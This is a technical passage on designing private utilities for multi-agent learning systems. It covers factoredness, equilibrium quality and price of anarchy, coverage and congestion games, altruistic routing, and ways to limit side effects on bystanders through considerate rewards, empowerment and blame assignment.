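*Disentangling Successor Features for Coordination in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a different version of the score, which sums over all pairs of joint actions, including pairs in which more than one agent's action differs. This version can give a factored system a low score. For example, the system of two agents with the bonus of 100 is factored, but G and the first agent's utility move in the same direction in only three of the six pairs of joint actions.

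In a large system nobody can check every change, so the designer takes a sample:

1. Run the system and record some of the joint actions that occur.
2. For each one, pick an agent at random and replace its action with another it could have taken, while all the other agents keep theirs.
3. Calculate the changes in g and G. If effects are delayed, run the simulation onwards from both versions with the same random numbers.
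4. Record whether the signs match, how much G changed and at what stage of the run the joint action occurred.

A sample without failures doesn't prove that the system is factored. If 300 random comparisons all agree, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1%, at the 95% confidence level.

### Where the failures are

Under the equal split, the signs agree in nine of the twelve unilateral comparisons for the three agents, so the overall score is 75%. The scores at individual joint actions differ from this figure.

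| Agents on A | G | Unilateral changes with matching signs |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 0 of 3 |
| 2 | 10 | 2 of 3 |
| 1 | 9 | 3 of 3 |
| 0 | 3 | 3 of 3 |

All three failures are moves between the best arrangement and the one where the agents settle, with all of them on A. There, their private utility gives the wrong score to every change they could make.

The designer should therefore take most of the sample from the end of a run, after the agents have learned. Agogino and Tumer sampled random play instead. They considered recording states during learning, but found little difference in a preliminary check on their own problem. For the three agents, however, the choice of sample makes the difference between 75% and zero.

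Failures also differ in how much they lower G. If 999 changes each alter G by 1 and the thousandth lowers it by 5,000, a score of 99.9% is not reassuring. But weighting each comparison by the change in G isn't enough. It would raise the equal split's score to 89%, because the largest changes occur when an agent leaves a crowded task B, which agents do only at the start. The designer needs to estimate both how much a failure would lower G and how often agents will face the choice that leads to it.

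Agogino and Tumer tried their test on 30 simulated rovers that moved around a plane to observe points of interest. G counted only the closest observation of each point. A selfish utility, which counted a rover's own observations even when another rover was closer, agreed with G more often than chance in most states. But a map of the scores showed that the selfish utility mostly disagreed with G in a band between 15 low-value points and a single high-value point. Rovers would not cross this band even when crossing would have raised G.

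Another difference utility that was tested took account only of other rovers within one move's distance, an area covering less than 3% of the plane. It was not fully factored, but it was easier to learn than the full difference utility and so did better when the points stayed in place. The full version did best when the points changed in every episode. A factoredness score slightly below 1 is therefore not enough reason to reject a utility. Calculating the scores was also 10 to 100 times faster than comparing the utilities by running the learning.

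### Agents that move at the same time

Even a perfect score covers only changes by one agent at a time. Suppose all three agents are on A and receive the removal utility. Each gets 1 and would get 2 by moving to B alone. If one moves, G rises from 9 to 10, but if all three move at once, G falls to 3. Each then gets 0 on B and would get 6 by moving back to A alone, so they all move back, and G keeps alternating between 9 and 3.

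The simplest remedy is to let the agents take turns, since agents that improve their utilities one at a time must eventually reach an equilibrium in a finite factored system. Paccagnan and Marden (2018), in *Utility Design for Distributed Resource Allocation*, note that turn-taking also works for any utility that depends only on how many agents choose each resource, because the agents are then playing a congestion game. If the agent that moves is chosen at random each time, the agents still reach an equilibrium with probability 1.

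Agents that take turns can settle quickly. Paccagnan and Marden simulated 100 storage stations that each chose which of 1,000 data items to keep. Over 100,000 cases, the stations needed between five and six rounds on average and never more than 11. But speed is not guaranteed in general. Gairing (2010) showed in *Covering Games* that finding an equilibrium can be PLS-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem in a large class of local-improvement searches. No known method is always fast for this class.

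Taking turns requires a clock or a signal that all agents follow. With *inertia*, which requires neither, an agent that would gain by moving does so only with some probability and otherwise stays where it is. If this probability is 1/3 and all three agents start on A, exactly one leaves with probability 4/9, and all three leave with probability 1/27. On average, the group reaches the best arrangement after about 2.3 rounds.

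Inertia works in any finite factored system for the same reason. From any joint action that isn't an equilibrium, there is some chance that exactly one of the agents who could gain will move. There is then some chance that agents will keep moving one at a time, and such a series of moves must end at an equilibrium. Since there are finitely many joint actions, the chance of reaching an equilibrium this way never falls below some fixed positive number, so the agents eventually reach one. They then stay there, provided that agents move only when they gain. In a large system, the chance that exactly one agent moves can be tiny unless each agent's probability of moving is low, but a low probability slows the process.

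These remedies assume that each agent can see, or at least measure, the effect of what the others do. In *Toward Understanding the Value of Anarchy*, Wesley and Brown (2026) studied agents that had removal utilities but couldn't see some of the others and treated them as absent. Such a utility is no longer G minus a term outside the agent's control, because both terms leave out the hidden agents, and there may be no equilibrium. For example, if three agents choose between two equally valuable resources and each sees only the next agent in a ring, each wants the resource that the agent it sees hasn't taken. With only two resources, at least one agent always shares a resource with the agent it sees, so it wants to move.

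### Poor equilibria

Taking turns doesn't help agents that have settled on an outcome that isn't the best one. In the team game with actions a and b, for example, two agents that both choose b stay there with a G of 5. If either switched alone, G would fall to 0, and they would have to switch together to reach 10.

Two ratios describe how good or bad the equilibria are. The *price of anarchy* is G at the worst Nash equilibrium divided by the highest possible G, and the *price of stability* uses the best equilibrium instead. Here they are 0.5 and 1. For the three agents under the equal split, both are 0.9, because there is only one equilibrium. (When G is a cost, both ratios are at least 1. The six drivers' total of 552 against the lowest possible 498 gives 1.11.)

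In a factored system the price of stability is always 1, because any joint action that maximises G is an equilibrium. Factoredness alone guarantees no positive lower bound on the price of anarchy. If G were 0.01 instead of 5 when both agents choose b, that joint action could still be an equilibrium, with a thousandth of the maximum G.

The designer can influence which equilibrium the agents reach, most simply by starting them near a good one. If nobody knows where that is, the agents can search for it by sometimes making choices that lower their utility. In *log-linear learning*, one agent at a time reconsiders its action and picks each option with probability proportional to e^(βg), where a larger β makes bad choices rarer. If G is an exact potential for the private utilities, the fraction of time the agents spend at each joint action is, in the long run, proportional to e^(βG). This is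 because the odds of moving one way or the other between two joint actions one move apart depend only on their difference in G. With these fractions, the agents move between the two equally often in each direction.

With β = 1, the two agents would both be on a 99.3% of the time. But if they both start on b, they need about 300 turns on average to reach a, because an agent on b has to make a move that lowers its utility by 5. With β = 0.5, they need about 27 turns but spend only 91% of their time there afterwards. In large systems the wait can be far longer. The method also needs an exact potential, since a utility whose changes match the system's only in sign can distort these odds.

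### A guarantee of one half

Some objectives rule out very bad equilibria. G is *submodular* if it has diminishing returns, so that what an agent adds never grows when the others do more. For a set of activities S, a larger set T that contains S, and a further activity x,

G(S and x) − G(S) ≥ G(T and x) − G(T).

The three agents' tasks have this property because each additional agent on a task adds no more than the one before. The two-agent example lacks it because *a* is worth nothing unless both agents choose it.

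Adrian Vetta proved in 2002 that every Nash equilibrium reaches at least half of the highest possible G for a wide class of submodular systems, subject to an additive term, as Liu, Chong and Pezeshki (2016), in *Performance Bounds for Nash Equilibria in Submodular Utility Systems with User Groups*, report. The term disappears if G is zero when nobody does anything and never falls when an agent does more. With the removal utility, the argument then goes as follows:

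1. Start at an equilibrium and imagine that each agent also performs the action it would take in the best outcome. G is then at least as high as in the best outcome, because doing more never lowers it.
2. Because of diminishing returns, the extra actions together add no more than the sum of what each agent would score if it alone switched to its action in the best outcome.
3. None of these scores is higher than what the agent gets now, or it would have switched.
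4. The agents' current scores add up to no more than G, again because of diminishing returns. So the best outcome is at most twice as good as the equilibrium.

A team game has the same equilibria as the removal utility, so it has the same guarantee. The guarantee also holds for any other utility that gives each agent at least its removal score, provided the agents' utilities sum to no more than G. The three agents' equal split meets both conditions, although it isn't factored.

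An example with two rovers comes close to this limit. Site X is worth 100, site Y 99 and site Z 1, and G is the total value of the sites that at least one rover visits. The first rover can reach X or Y, and the second can reach X or Z. G is highest, at 199, when the first rover visits Y and the second visits X. If the first visits X and the second visits Z, G is only 101, about 51% of the best value, but this is still an equilibrium because neither rover can raise G by moving alone. Moving the first to Y would replace a value of 100 with 99, and moving the second to X would lose 1 and add nothing, because the first already visits X.

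The ratio would be exactly one half only if Y were worth 100 and Z nothing. The first rover would then be indifferent between X and Y, and any increase in Y's value would make it switch to Y. Researchers have found the same fragility in other worst cases. *The Price of Anarchy is Fragile in Single-Selection Coverage Games* (2021) shows that tiny changes to a worst-case problem can make its equilibria optimal. *On the Fragility of Worst-Case Nash Equilibria in Atomic Congestion Games* (2026) shows that every agent in a worst-case congestion game is indifferent between its equilibrium action and its action in an optimal outcome, and concludes that such equilibria are probably rare.

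This argument applies only to the exact worst case. With values of 100, 99 and 1, the bad equilibrium is almost as bad, but each rover loses 1 by leaving its site, so small changes in the values don't remove the equilibrium.

### What happens in typical problems

Wesley and Brown measured how often bad equilibria occur. They generated 18,000 random coverage problems, in which two to six agents each pick one resource and G is the total value of the resources covered. Every agent had the removal utility and could see all the other agents.

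| Share of the highest possible G | All 18,000 problems | The 9,647 with equilibria of different values |
|---|---|---|
| Worst equilibrium, on average | 95.2% | 91.1% |
| Average equilibrium | 98.1% | 96.5% |
| Equilibrium reached by taking turns, on average | 98.5% | 97.2% |

No equilibrium fell below 51.5%. Taking turns also led to better equilibria than picking one at random, but by less than one percentage point. When Wesley and Brown hid some agents from others in about 270,000 versions of these problems, only 3.9% of the versions had an outcome at or below one half.

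These averages are encouraging, but they come from small problems with values drawn from a uniform distribution, so they don't show what happens in a large system with a few very valuable resources. Letting agents take turns until they settle doesn't improve the worst-case guarantee. *Best Response Sequences and Tradeoffs in Submodular Resource Allocation Games* (2024) proves that, for the class of games it studies, the guarantee with unlimited rounds is exactly the price of anarchy.

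### Utilities that give up factoredness

A designer who wants a guarantee better than one half for coverage problems has to use a utility that isn't factored. Suppose the two rovers split a site's value equally when both visit it. If the first is at X and the second is at Z, the second gains by moving to X, where it gets 50 instead of 1, and G falls from 101 to 100. The first rover then gets only 50 at X, so it moves to Y for 99, and G rises to 199. The rovers escape the bad equilibrium because the utility rewards the second rover's move even though it lowers G.

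The same reward does harm when the sites have different values. If Y and Z are both worth 49, one rover should visit X and the other should visit its own second site, for a G of 149. Under the equal split, both go to X, because half of X's value of 100 is more than 49.

| Values of X, Y and Z | Equilibria with the removal utility | Equilibria with the equal split | Highest possible G |
|---|---|---|---|
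| 100, 99, 1 | 101 and 199 | 199 | 199 |
| 100, 49, 49 | 149 | 100 | 149 |

For two agents, the equal split has the best possible price of anarchy, 2/3. With more agents, it is no longer the best rule, and its guarantee approaches one half. Among rules that give each agent a fraction of a resource's value based only on how many agents chose that resource, Gairing found the best one for any number of agents.

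| Rule | Alone | With 2 agents there | With 3 | With 4 | Price of anarchy, any number of agents | Price of stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Equal split | 1 | 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Gairing's rule | 1 | 0.418 | 0.254 | 0.180 | 0.632 | 0.632 |

The figure 0.632 is 1 − 1/e, and Gairing proved that no such rule can guarantee more. When several agents are at the same resource, his rule gives each of them less than an equal share but more than nothing, so the second rover still has a reason to push the first out of X.

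The lower price of stability in the last row is unavoidable. *Multiagent Coverage Problems* (Ramaswamy, Paccagnan and Marden, 2017) proved that if the fraction never rises when more agents arrive, any rule of this kind that guarantees more than half the optimum at the worst equilibrium must guarantee less than the full optimum at the best one. By the paper's formula, raising the guarantee at the worst equilibrium from 50% to 60% lowers the guarantee at the best from 100% to 75%. The two are equal when the guarantee at the worst equilibrium reaches its maximum of 63.2%.

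Agents can avoid this trade-off if they know a little more. Ramaswamy and colleagues let each agent compare the best free resource it can reach with the best free one that other agents could take if they made room for it. If its own is at least as good, the agent uses the removal utility, and otherwise it uses Gairing's rule. In the first example, the second rover can reach only one free site, Z, worth 1, while the first rover could take Y, worth 99. The second rover therefore uses Gairing's rule and moves to X. In the second example, each rover's own free site is as good as the other's, so both use the removal utility and don't crowd together. This combination guarantees 63.2% of the optimum at the worst equilibrium and the full optimum at the best.

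Paccagnan and Marden compared the rules on 100,000 random problems. In each problem, ten vehicles each chose between two targets, and each vehicle had an 80% chance of success at the target it chose. They calculated the best rule for this objective and then found the worst equilibrium of every problem.

| Rule | Guaranteed share of the optimum | Lowest share found |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | 55.6% | 71.5% |
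| Equal split | 56.8% | 74.4% |
| Best rule | 68.8% | 80.2% |

With the best rule, fewer problems also fell below any given level up to 95% of the optimum, so its advantage wasn't limited to a few extreme cases. But this comparison covers only the worst equilibrium of each problem, and agents often reach a better one. Wesley and Brown measured the outcomes agents reached, but only with the removal utility, so neither experiment shows which rule gives the higher G in ordinary use.

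The advantage also depends on reliable communication. Singh and Brown (2026) proved in *Deriving the Pure Price of Anarchy for Networked Resource Allocation Games* that if even one agent can't see another, no rule can guarantee more than half of the optimal system utility in coverage problems. The removal utility still guarantees half as long as at least one agent in every pair can see the other.

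When returns increase instead of diminishing, all the guarantees can be poor. Suppose j agents on a task produce j² times its value. Ten agents working alone on separate tasks of value 1 produce 10 in total. Together they would produce 100 on an empty task of the same value, but none has a reason to start on it first. By Paccagnan and Marden's formula, the best guarantee for up to ten agents is 10%, which the equal split achieves, while the removal utility guarantees only 5.3%. The removal utility rewards joining a crowd so strongly that agents may stay crowded on a task of low value. Singh and Brown showed that a utility that ignores the other agents entirely is also optimal for this kind of objective, whatever the agents can see.

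### Altruistic drivers

In traffic, an altruist is a driver who minimises the total delay instead of his own. If all drivers are altruists, they play a team game, which is factored, but their worst equilibrium can be much worse than that of selfish drivers.

Suppose three drivers, arranged in a ring, each have a ramp and a bridge. A ramp delays every car on it by 6 times the number of cars on it, and a bridge by 10 times. Each driver can take the short route, over his own ramp and bridge, or the long route, over the next driver's ramp and the other two drivers' bridges.

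| Routes | Delay of the driver who may switch | Total delay |
|---|---|---|
| All three short | 16 | 48 |
| All three long | 46 | 138 |
| One switches from long to short | 42 | 140 |

The short route is quicker for a selfish driver whatever the others do, so selfish drivers settle at the best total of 48. Altruists who start on the long routes stay there, at nearly three times that total. A driver who switched alone would save himself 4 but delay the other two by a total of 6, because their long routes cross his bridge.

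If the ramp delay were 10 per car instead of 6, the long routes would also be an equilibrium for selfish drivers, with a total delay 2.5 times the best possible. Each driver would then have a delay of 50 on either route, and a worst case that depends on such a tie can disappear when the delays change slightly. With 6 per car, an altruist who switched would raise the total by 2, so the long routes remain an equilibrium for altruists under small changes in the delays.

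Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues (*The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games*, 2011) proved that the worst-case ratio rises with the degree of altruism in linear congestion games and in games where users share the cost of what they use. The ratio stays the same in the submodular systems that Vetta's theorem covers. In linear congestion games where all drivers have the same options and each uses a single road, their upper limit on the ratio falls as altruism increases. *When Smoothness is Not Enough* (2019) gives a linear program (a standard kind of optimisation problem) that calculates exact ratios for congestion games with altruistic users, so a designer doesn't have to rely on general limits.

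In very heavy traffic, where one car makes no measurable difference, altruism by every driver removes all the inefficiency, but altruism by only some drivers may not. Brown (2020), in *Partial Altruism is Worse than Complete Selfishness in Nonatomic Congestion Games*, studied such traffic on networks built by joining roads end to end or side by side, comparing the worst congestion with some altruists to the congestion if everyone were selfish. The possible harm from partial altruism was greatest when exactly half the traffic was altruistic, and it disappeared as the fraction approached zero or one. It was also larger on roads where delays rise more steeply with traffic.

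This matters for a city that introduces cooperative self-driving cars gradually, because the cars could make traffic worse before they improve it. *Altruism Improves Congestion in Series-Parallel Nonatomic Congestion Games* (2024) identifies road networks where this can't happen. For other networks, the designer should simulate the intermediate stages of the introduction as well as the final one.

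### Choosing between the two kinds of utility

A factored utility is better when the designer can start the agents in a good state, let them search for one, or run them several times and keep the best result. It is also better when agents may lose contact with each other, because the alternatives then lose their guaranteed advantage in coverage problems. Once agents with a factored utility are at the best joint action, they have no reason to leave it, which matters if the designer plans to improve the system step by step.

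A rule like Gairing's suits a system that has to work on the first attempt, from any starting point, on problems nobody has seen in advance. It requires an objective of the right kind and agents that can count how many others have chosen each resource. On a road network, selfish drivers may do better or worse than altruistic ones, so the designer has to calculate the equilibria of that network.

If the problem stays the same for long enough, the designer can have the agents take turns under Gairing's rule until they settle, then switch them to the removal utility. In a coverage problem, the first stage guarantees at least 63.2% of the optimum. After the switch, whenever a single agent moves and gains, G also rises, so the result can't fall below 63.2%. For example, suppose site X is worth 100 and the other two sites are worth 40 each. Under Gairing's rule, both rovers go to X, where each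 gets 41.8 instead of 40, and G is 100. After the switch, one of them moves to another site and G rises to 140.

Starting selfish and then becoming altruistic also works for the drivers. The three in the ring reach the short routes while they are selfish and stay there when they become altruists. The six drivers with the shortcut settle at a total of 552 while they are selfish. Once each cares about the total, the two on the shortcut leave it one at a time, and the total falls to 524 and then to 498.

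## Harms that a factored system still allows

In a factored system, an agent can't gain by lowering the system utility, G, but it can gain by lowering other agents' utilities. Wolpert and Tumer warn that one agent's gain can have "arbitrarily adverse effects on other private utilities". Economists would call this harm an externality, because the agent that causes it doesn't have to bear it.

The damage has no limit, as the example of the two agents with the bonus of 100 shows. Suppose the first has chosen b and the second a, so that G is 0 and the second agent has its bonus. If the first switches to a, its own utility and G both rise by 10, while the second agent's utility falls from 100 to 10. The system would still be factored if the bonus were a million, and the second agent would then lose 999,990.

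An agent can also hurt its own future. Wolpert and Tumer describe a person whose G covers a lifetime of rewards but gives much less weight to later ones. Living extravagantly now raises G but lowers the person's utility measured from a later date.

### Who loses in the bar problem

In the bar problem, the system does best when 6 agents attend on each of six nights and the other 132 attend on the seventh. If visitors share a night's yield equally, receiving exp(−x/6) each when x agents attend, most agents do better when attendance is spread evenly across the nights.

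| Attendance | Share of each of the 36 | Share of each of the 132 | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 on every night | 0.018 | 0.018 | 3.1 |
| 6 on six nights, 132 on the seventh | 0.37 | 0.0000000003 | 13.2 |

G more than quadruples, but 132 of the 168 agents lose almost everything they had. If one of those 132 moved to a quiet night, its share would rise to 0.311. The six agents already there would lose a total of 0.339, though, so G would fall and the removal utility discourages the move.

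The private utilities don't reveal this loss. With the removal utility, each agent scores −0.058 when attendance is even. Every score is higher at the best attendance, at 0.034 for the 36 and just below zero for the 132. A removal utility measures what an agent contributes, not how well it fares. That does no harm if the agents are only programs that learn from numbers, but if each one books a night out for a customer, the designer has to track the customers' benefits separately.

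Three kinds of harm can remain in a factored system, and they need different remedies.

| Harm | Example | Remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Other agents' gains outweigh an agent's loss in G | The 132 visitors on the crowded night | A G that gives more weight to the worst-off, a floor for each agent, or compensation |
| G leaves out a person or thing | Workers who can't get through a corridor full of robots | Adding the loss to G |
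| An agent reduces what others can still achieve | A worker who goes home with the only key | A penalty for the reduction, or a G that counts it |

### A different G

A designer who cares most about the worst-off could make G the smallest share that any agent receives. In a single week, this G is highest when attendance is even, but it gives agents little guidance toward even attendance. If two nights have 50 visitors each and the others have fewer, an agent that leaves one of the crowded nights doesn't raise the smallest share, because the other night still has 50. A factored system could therefore remain at this uneven attendance.

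The sum of the logarithms of all the shares works better, because halving a small share then lowers G as much as halving a large one. In the bar problem, this G equals −(x₁² + … + x₇²)/6, where x₁ to x₇ are the attendances. An agent that moves from a night with x visitors to one with y changes G by (x − y − 1)/3. G rises exactly when the agent's new night is less crowded than its old one was, so the agents can stop only when attendance is spread evenly across the nights.

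The agent's equal share also rises in exactly these cases. The equal split is therefore factored for the sum of logarithms, though not for the total yield, and the factored condition doesn't determine which G is right. Judged by the sum of logarithms, the agents with the equal split in the 1999 experiment came close to the best outcome, even though their average weekly total was only 3.25.

### Floors and compensation

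Taking turns would help here, as it did when only one night had any value. Over 14 weeks the quiet nights have 504 places, three for each agent. Each agent would receive about 1.10, compared with 0.26 if attendance were even every week. But a G that only adds up the yields gives agents no reason to take turns, because its value stays the same when two agents swap places. The designer has to add a rota or use a G that depends on what each agent receives over the whole period.

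If the benefits are money, the agents could also pool them and get G/168 each, or about 0.079, which is more than four times an agent's share under even attendance. These payments are as hard to learn from as any team reward, but the designer could train the software with the removal utility and pay its owners from the pool. An owner with no other interests in the outcome would have no reason to reprogram the software to lower G.

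A floor on an agent's score can remove its incentive to choose the better action for the system. Suppose the designer raises any score below 2 to 2. When the other two agents are on task A, the third agent's removal utility is 1 on A and 2 on B. With the floor, it gets 2 either way, so it may stay on A and leave G at 9 instead of 10. Adding 1 to the agent's score regardless of its action avoids this, because it then gets 2 on A and 3 on B. The amount added can depend on what the other agents do, so the designer can add more for an agent whom the others have put in a bad position, but it must not depend on the agent's own action.

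### Considerate agents

Compensation is less useful when an agent takes away options that nobody can restore. Early work on side effects in reinforcement learning often penalised an agent for reducing its *own* ability to do other things later. Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, a paper that appeared at a conference in 2022, made the agent consider other agents' prospects instead. When it finishes its task, it receives an extra reward of

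γα₂ Σ P(V) V(s′).

Here s′ is the state the agent leaves behind, V(s′) is the total reward someone else could expect from that state, and P(V) is the probability that V is the right estimate. The discount factor is γ. The coefficient α₁ multiplies the agent's own reward, and the "caring coefficient" α₂ sets how much others count.

In one simulation, two agents working at the same time both needed the same key to enter a factory. The first learned from its own reward plus α₂ times the second agent's reward, while the second followed a fixed routine.

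| α₂ | First agent's behaviour | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/90 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| Between 1/90 and 1 | Returns the key on its way out | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | Lets the second agent use the key first | −33 | −25 | −58 |

Returning the key costs the first agent 1 and saves the second agent 90, so the first agent will return it even if α₂, the weight it gives the second agent's reward, is very small. When α₂ is exactly 1, the first agent's utility is the sum of the two rewards, as in a team game. When α₂ is above 1, the first agent only takes on a cost of 8 that the second agent would otherwise bear.

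An agent that cares too much about another agent can lower the system's total utility. In another example, one agent loses 20 whenever somebody walks through its garden. The acting agent, whose caring coefficient for the gardener is 10, loses 50 by building a fence, which also forces a third agent to take a longer path. The fence saves the gardener 20, so the three agents together lose more than 30.

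Alamdari and colleagues also tried rules based on the worst case or on losses alone. In one test, each agent leaves a doll for the next one to play with. Under the average rule, the doll ended up near most of the agents, and under the worst-case rule, it ended up as close as possible to the furthest one. Under the rule that counts only losses, the doll stayed where it was, because moving it would have made one agent worse off.

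The method assumes that the acting agent can estimate others' prospects and compare their rewards on one scale. It can also give an agent a reason never to finish its task, since the penalty comes only at the end. Alamdari and colleagues proved that an optimal agent will still finish if it doesn't discount future rewards, every step reduces its total reward, and finishing is always possible.

### Assistants that take away a bystander's control

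In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) measured the loss of options without estimating anyone's rewards. They used *empowerment*, which measures how much a person's own actions determine the state the person ends up in. In their simulations, an assistant moved boxes on a 5 × 5 grid to help a user, while a bystander pursued its own goals. The assistant either inferred the user's goal or tried to maximise the user's empowerment. They counted the bystander as disempowered if it had less empowerment than with an assistant that acted at random.

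| What the assistant could do | Disempowered, assistant maximises the user's empowerment | Disempowered, assistant infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Each row covers 100 random layouts. If G is the user's benefit, the assistant is perfectly factored, because it is the only learning agent and pursues G itself. The bystander loses control because G doesn't include the bystander's benefit. The first column of results shows that a more capable assistant isn't always worse for the bystander. But the ability to freeze the bystander did great harm when the assistant pursued an inferred goal.

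The random assistant is a debatable standard. In one layout the bystander starts trapped in a corner, and the trained assistant never frees it. This counts as disempowerment because a random assistant would sometimes move the box. Under the rule of Alamdari and colleagues, which counts only losses from the starting position, the assistant has taken nothing away.

### Blame for joint side effects

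Some harms arise only when several agents act together. One robot with a large shelf may leave room in a warehouse corridor, while several block it. Rustagi and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment*, divide the penalty for such a harm among the robots:

1. Each robot plans the best way to do its own task.
2. A central monitor calculates the joint penalty for the combined plans.
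3. For each robot, the monitor finds the lowest penalty that would have resulted if that robot alone had done something different, such as carrying a smaller shelf.
4. Each robot gets a part of the penalty in proportion to b = ½ × (the highest possible penalty + the current penalty − that lowest penalty), apart from a tiny constant.
5. The robots plan again, with their tasks first and their parts of the penalty second.

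Suppose the current penalty is 10, the highest possible. One robot could have cut it to 2, and the other couldn't have changed it. Their values of b are 9 and 5, so the second robot receives a penalty of 3.6 for a harm it couldn't prevent. The second robot bears no responsibility on the counterfactual view, which *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025) illustrates with a lorry that can't stop before hitting a braking car.

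The parts add up to the joint penalty, but a robot can sometimes reduce its part by making the harm worse. Suppose the penalty is 6 if two robots both carry tall loads, 7 if only the first switches to a wide load, 10 if only the second does, and 0 if both do. When the first switches, the joint penalty rises from 6 to 7, but its part falls from 3.6 to 2.75 because the second robot could now bring the penalty down to 0 by switching too. A difference penalty, with the first robot clamped to a tall load, would give it 0 before the switch and 1 after. The problem doesn't arise if the penalty depends only on how many robots carry large shelves and each additional one adds less than the last.

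In a test with two real robots, Rustagi and Saisubramanian's method reduced the share of harmful states the robots encountered to 10.3%, from 40.3% when they ignored side effects. The difference reward gave 38.9% and the considerate reward gave 46.8%, but Rustagi and Saisubramanian had adapted both to their setting, so the test doesn't show how the original versions would do. Their method puts the task strictly first, so unless the designer allows some slack, a robot won't delay its task even slightly to prevent serious damage.

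Teng, Li and Huang (2026), in *CARGO*, assign blame to automated cars that merge onto a motorway among human drivers. They compare the risk of a car's action, averaged over the worst outcomes, with the risk under a safe reference policy, and hold the car responsible only for the excess. Each car also has a limit on its expected safety cost, and training requires larger corrections from cars that have more room to reduce their risk. In simulated heavy traffic, the success rate was 66% higher and the crash rate 56% lower, in relative terms, than with the best competing method. The team reward sums only the automated cars' rewards, so a manoeuvre that merely delays human drivers doesn't directly reduce it.

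In *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (2025), penalties grow with an agent's responsibility score. Under its formula, halving the permitted harm doubles the smallest penalty guaranteed to keep harm within the limit, all else being equal. The paper concludes that such penalties can limit harm while preserving total welfare. This can't hold for every system, because a penalty large enough to remove a bad equilibrium may also remove the best one.

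### When a penalty breaks factoredness

Suppose the designer subtracts a penalty p from an agent's difference utility. When the agent changes its action, its utility now changes by the change in G minus the change in p. If a new action would raise G but raise p by more, the agent won't switch to it. If p changes while G stays the same, the agent has a preference where it should be indifferent. A penalty that doesn't depend on the agent's action avoids both problems, but it doesn't influence the agent.

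The designer may want to override G if it omits a real harm. But a penalty can produce a worse result than no penalty, even by the designer's corrected standard. Suppose task A makes a noise that harms the neighbours by 1.5, however many agents work on it.

| Agents on A | G | Cost of noise | G minus noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 1.5 | 7.5 |
| 2 | 10 | 1.5 | 8.5 |
| 1 | 9 | 1.5 | 7.5 |
| 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

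The best state still has two agents on A. The designer could keep the removal utility and subtract 1.5 from the score of every agent on A. With one agent on each task, the remaining agent would then get 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 on A and 1 on B, so it would choose B. The agents would settle with one on A. The neighbours would hear as much noise as before, and the system would produce less.

The designer can avoid this by subtracting the noise from G first and then building new removal utilities. The second agent on A adds no noise, so it gets 2 there and 1 on B, and chooses A. The first agent on A has the whole 1.5 subtracted from its utility, but A is still better for it than B. The agents settle with two on A, where the corrected G is highest. The designer could get the same result by subtracting from each agent's utility the noise it adds compared with its absence. This must be done for all the agents.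 If it is done for only one, that agent pursues the corrected G while the others pursue the old one, and they may work against each other.

A penalty also needs a task reward alongside it. In *RLVP* (2026), training with a penalty alone reduced task success to zero in every run, because an agent can avoid penalties by doing nothing useful. Adding a penalty for the harm to G combines it with the task reward, but an agent will still do nothing if the designer gives the harm too much weight.

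### When nobody knows what to add

A designer can add a harm to G only if they know that G has left it out. Rustagi and Saisubramanian note that side effects are hard to identify before a system is in use, and their monitor either starts with a model of the penalty or learns one from people.

A general measure such as empowerment covers some unknown harms, because it doesn't require a list of what bystanders want. Yang and colleagues added the bystander's empowerment to the user's, with equal weights. The new objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, and made no significant difference in the rest. It also significantly reduced the user's reward, and they acknowledge that there is no ground truth for the weights. Empowerment would miss harms that leave a person's control intact, such as noise, and damage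 to things that don't act.

The designer will probably have to correct G, the system's utility, after people report harms. This is easier if a fixed rule derives all the private utilities from G, because the designer can then correct G once and recalculate them. With separate penalties, the designer would have to recheck each agent's penalty individually. In either case, the agents still have to learn their new utilities, and people harmed in the meantime can only receive compensation.
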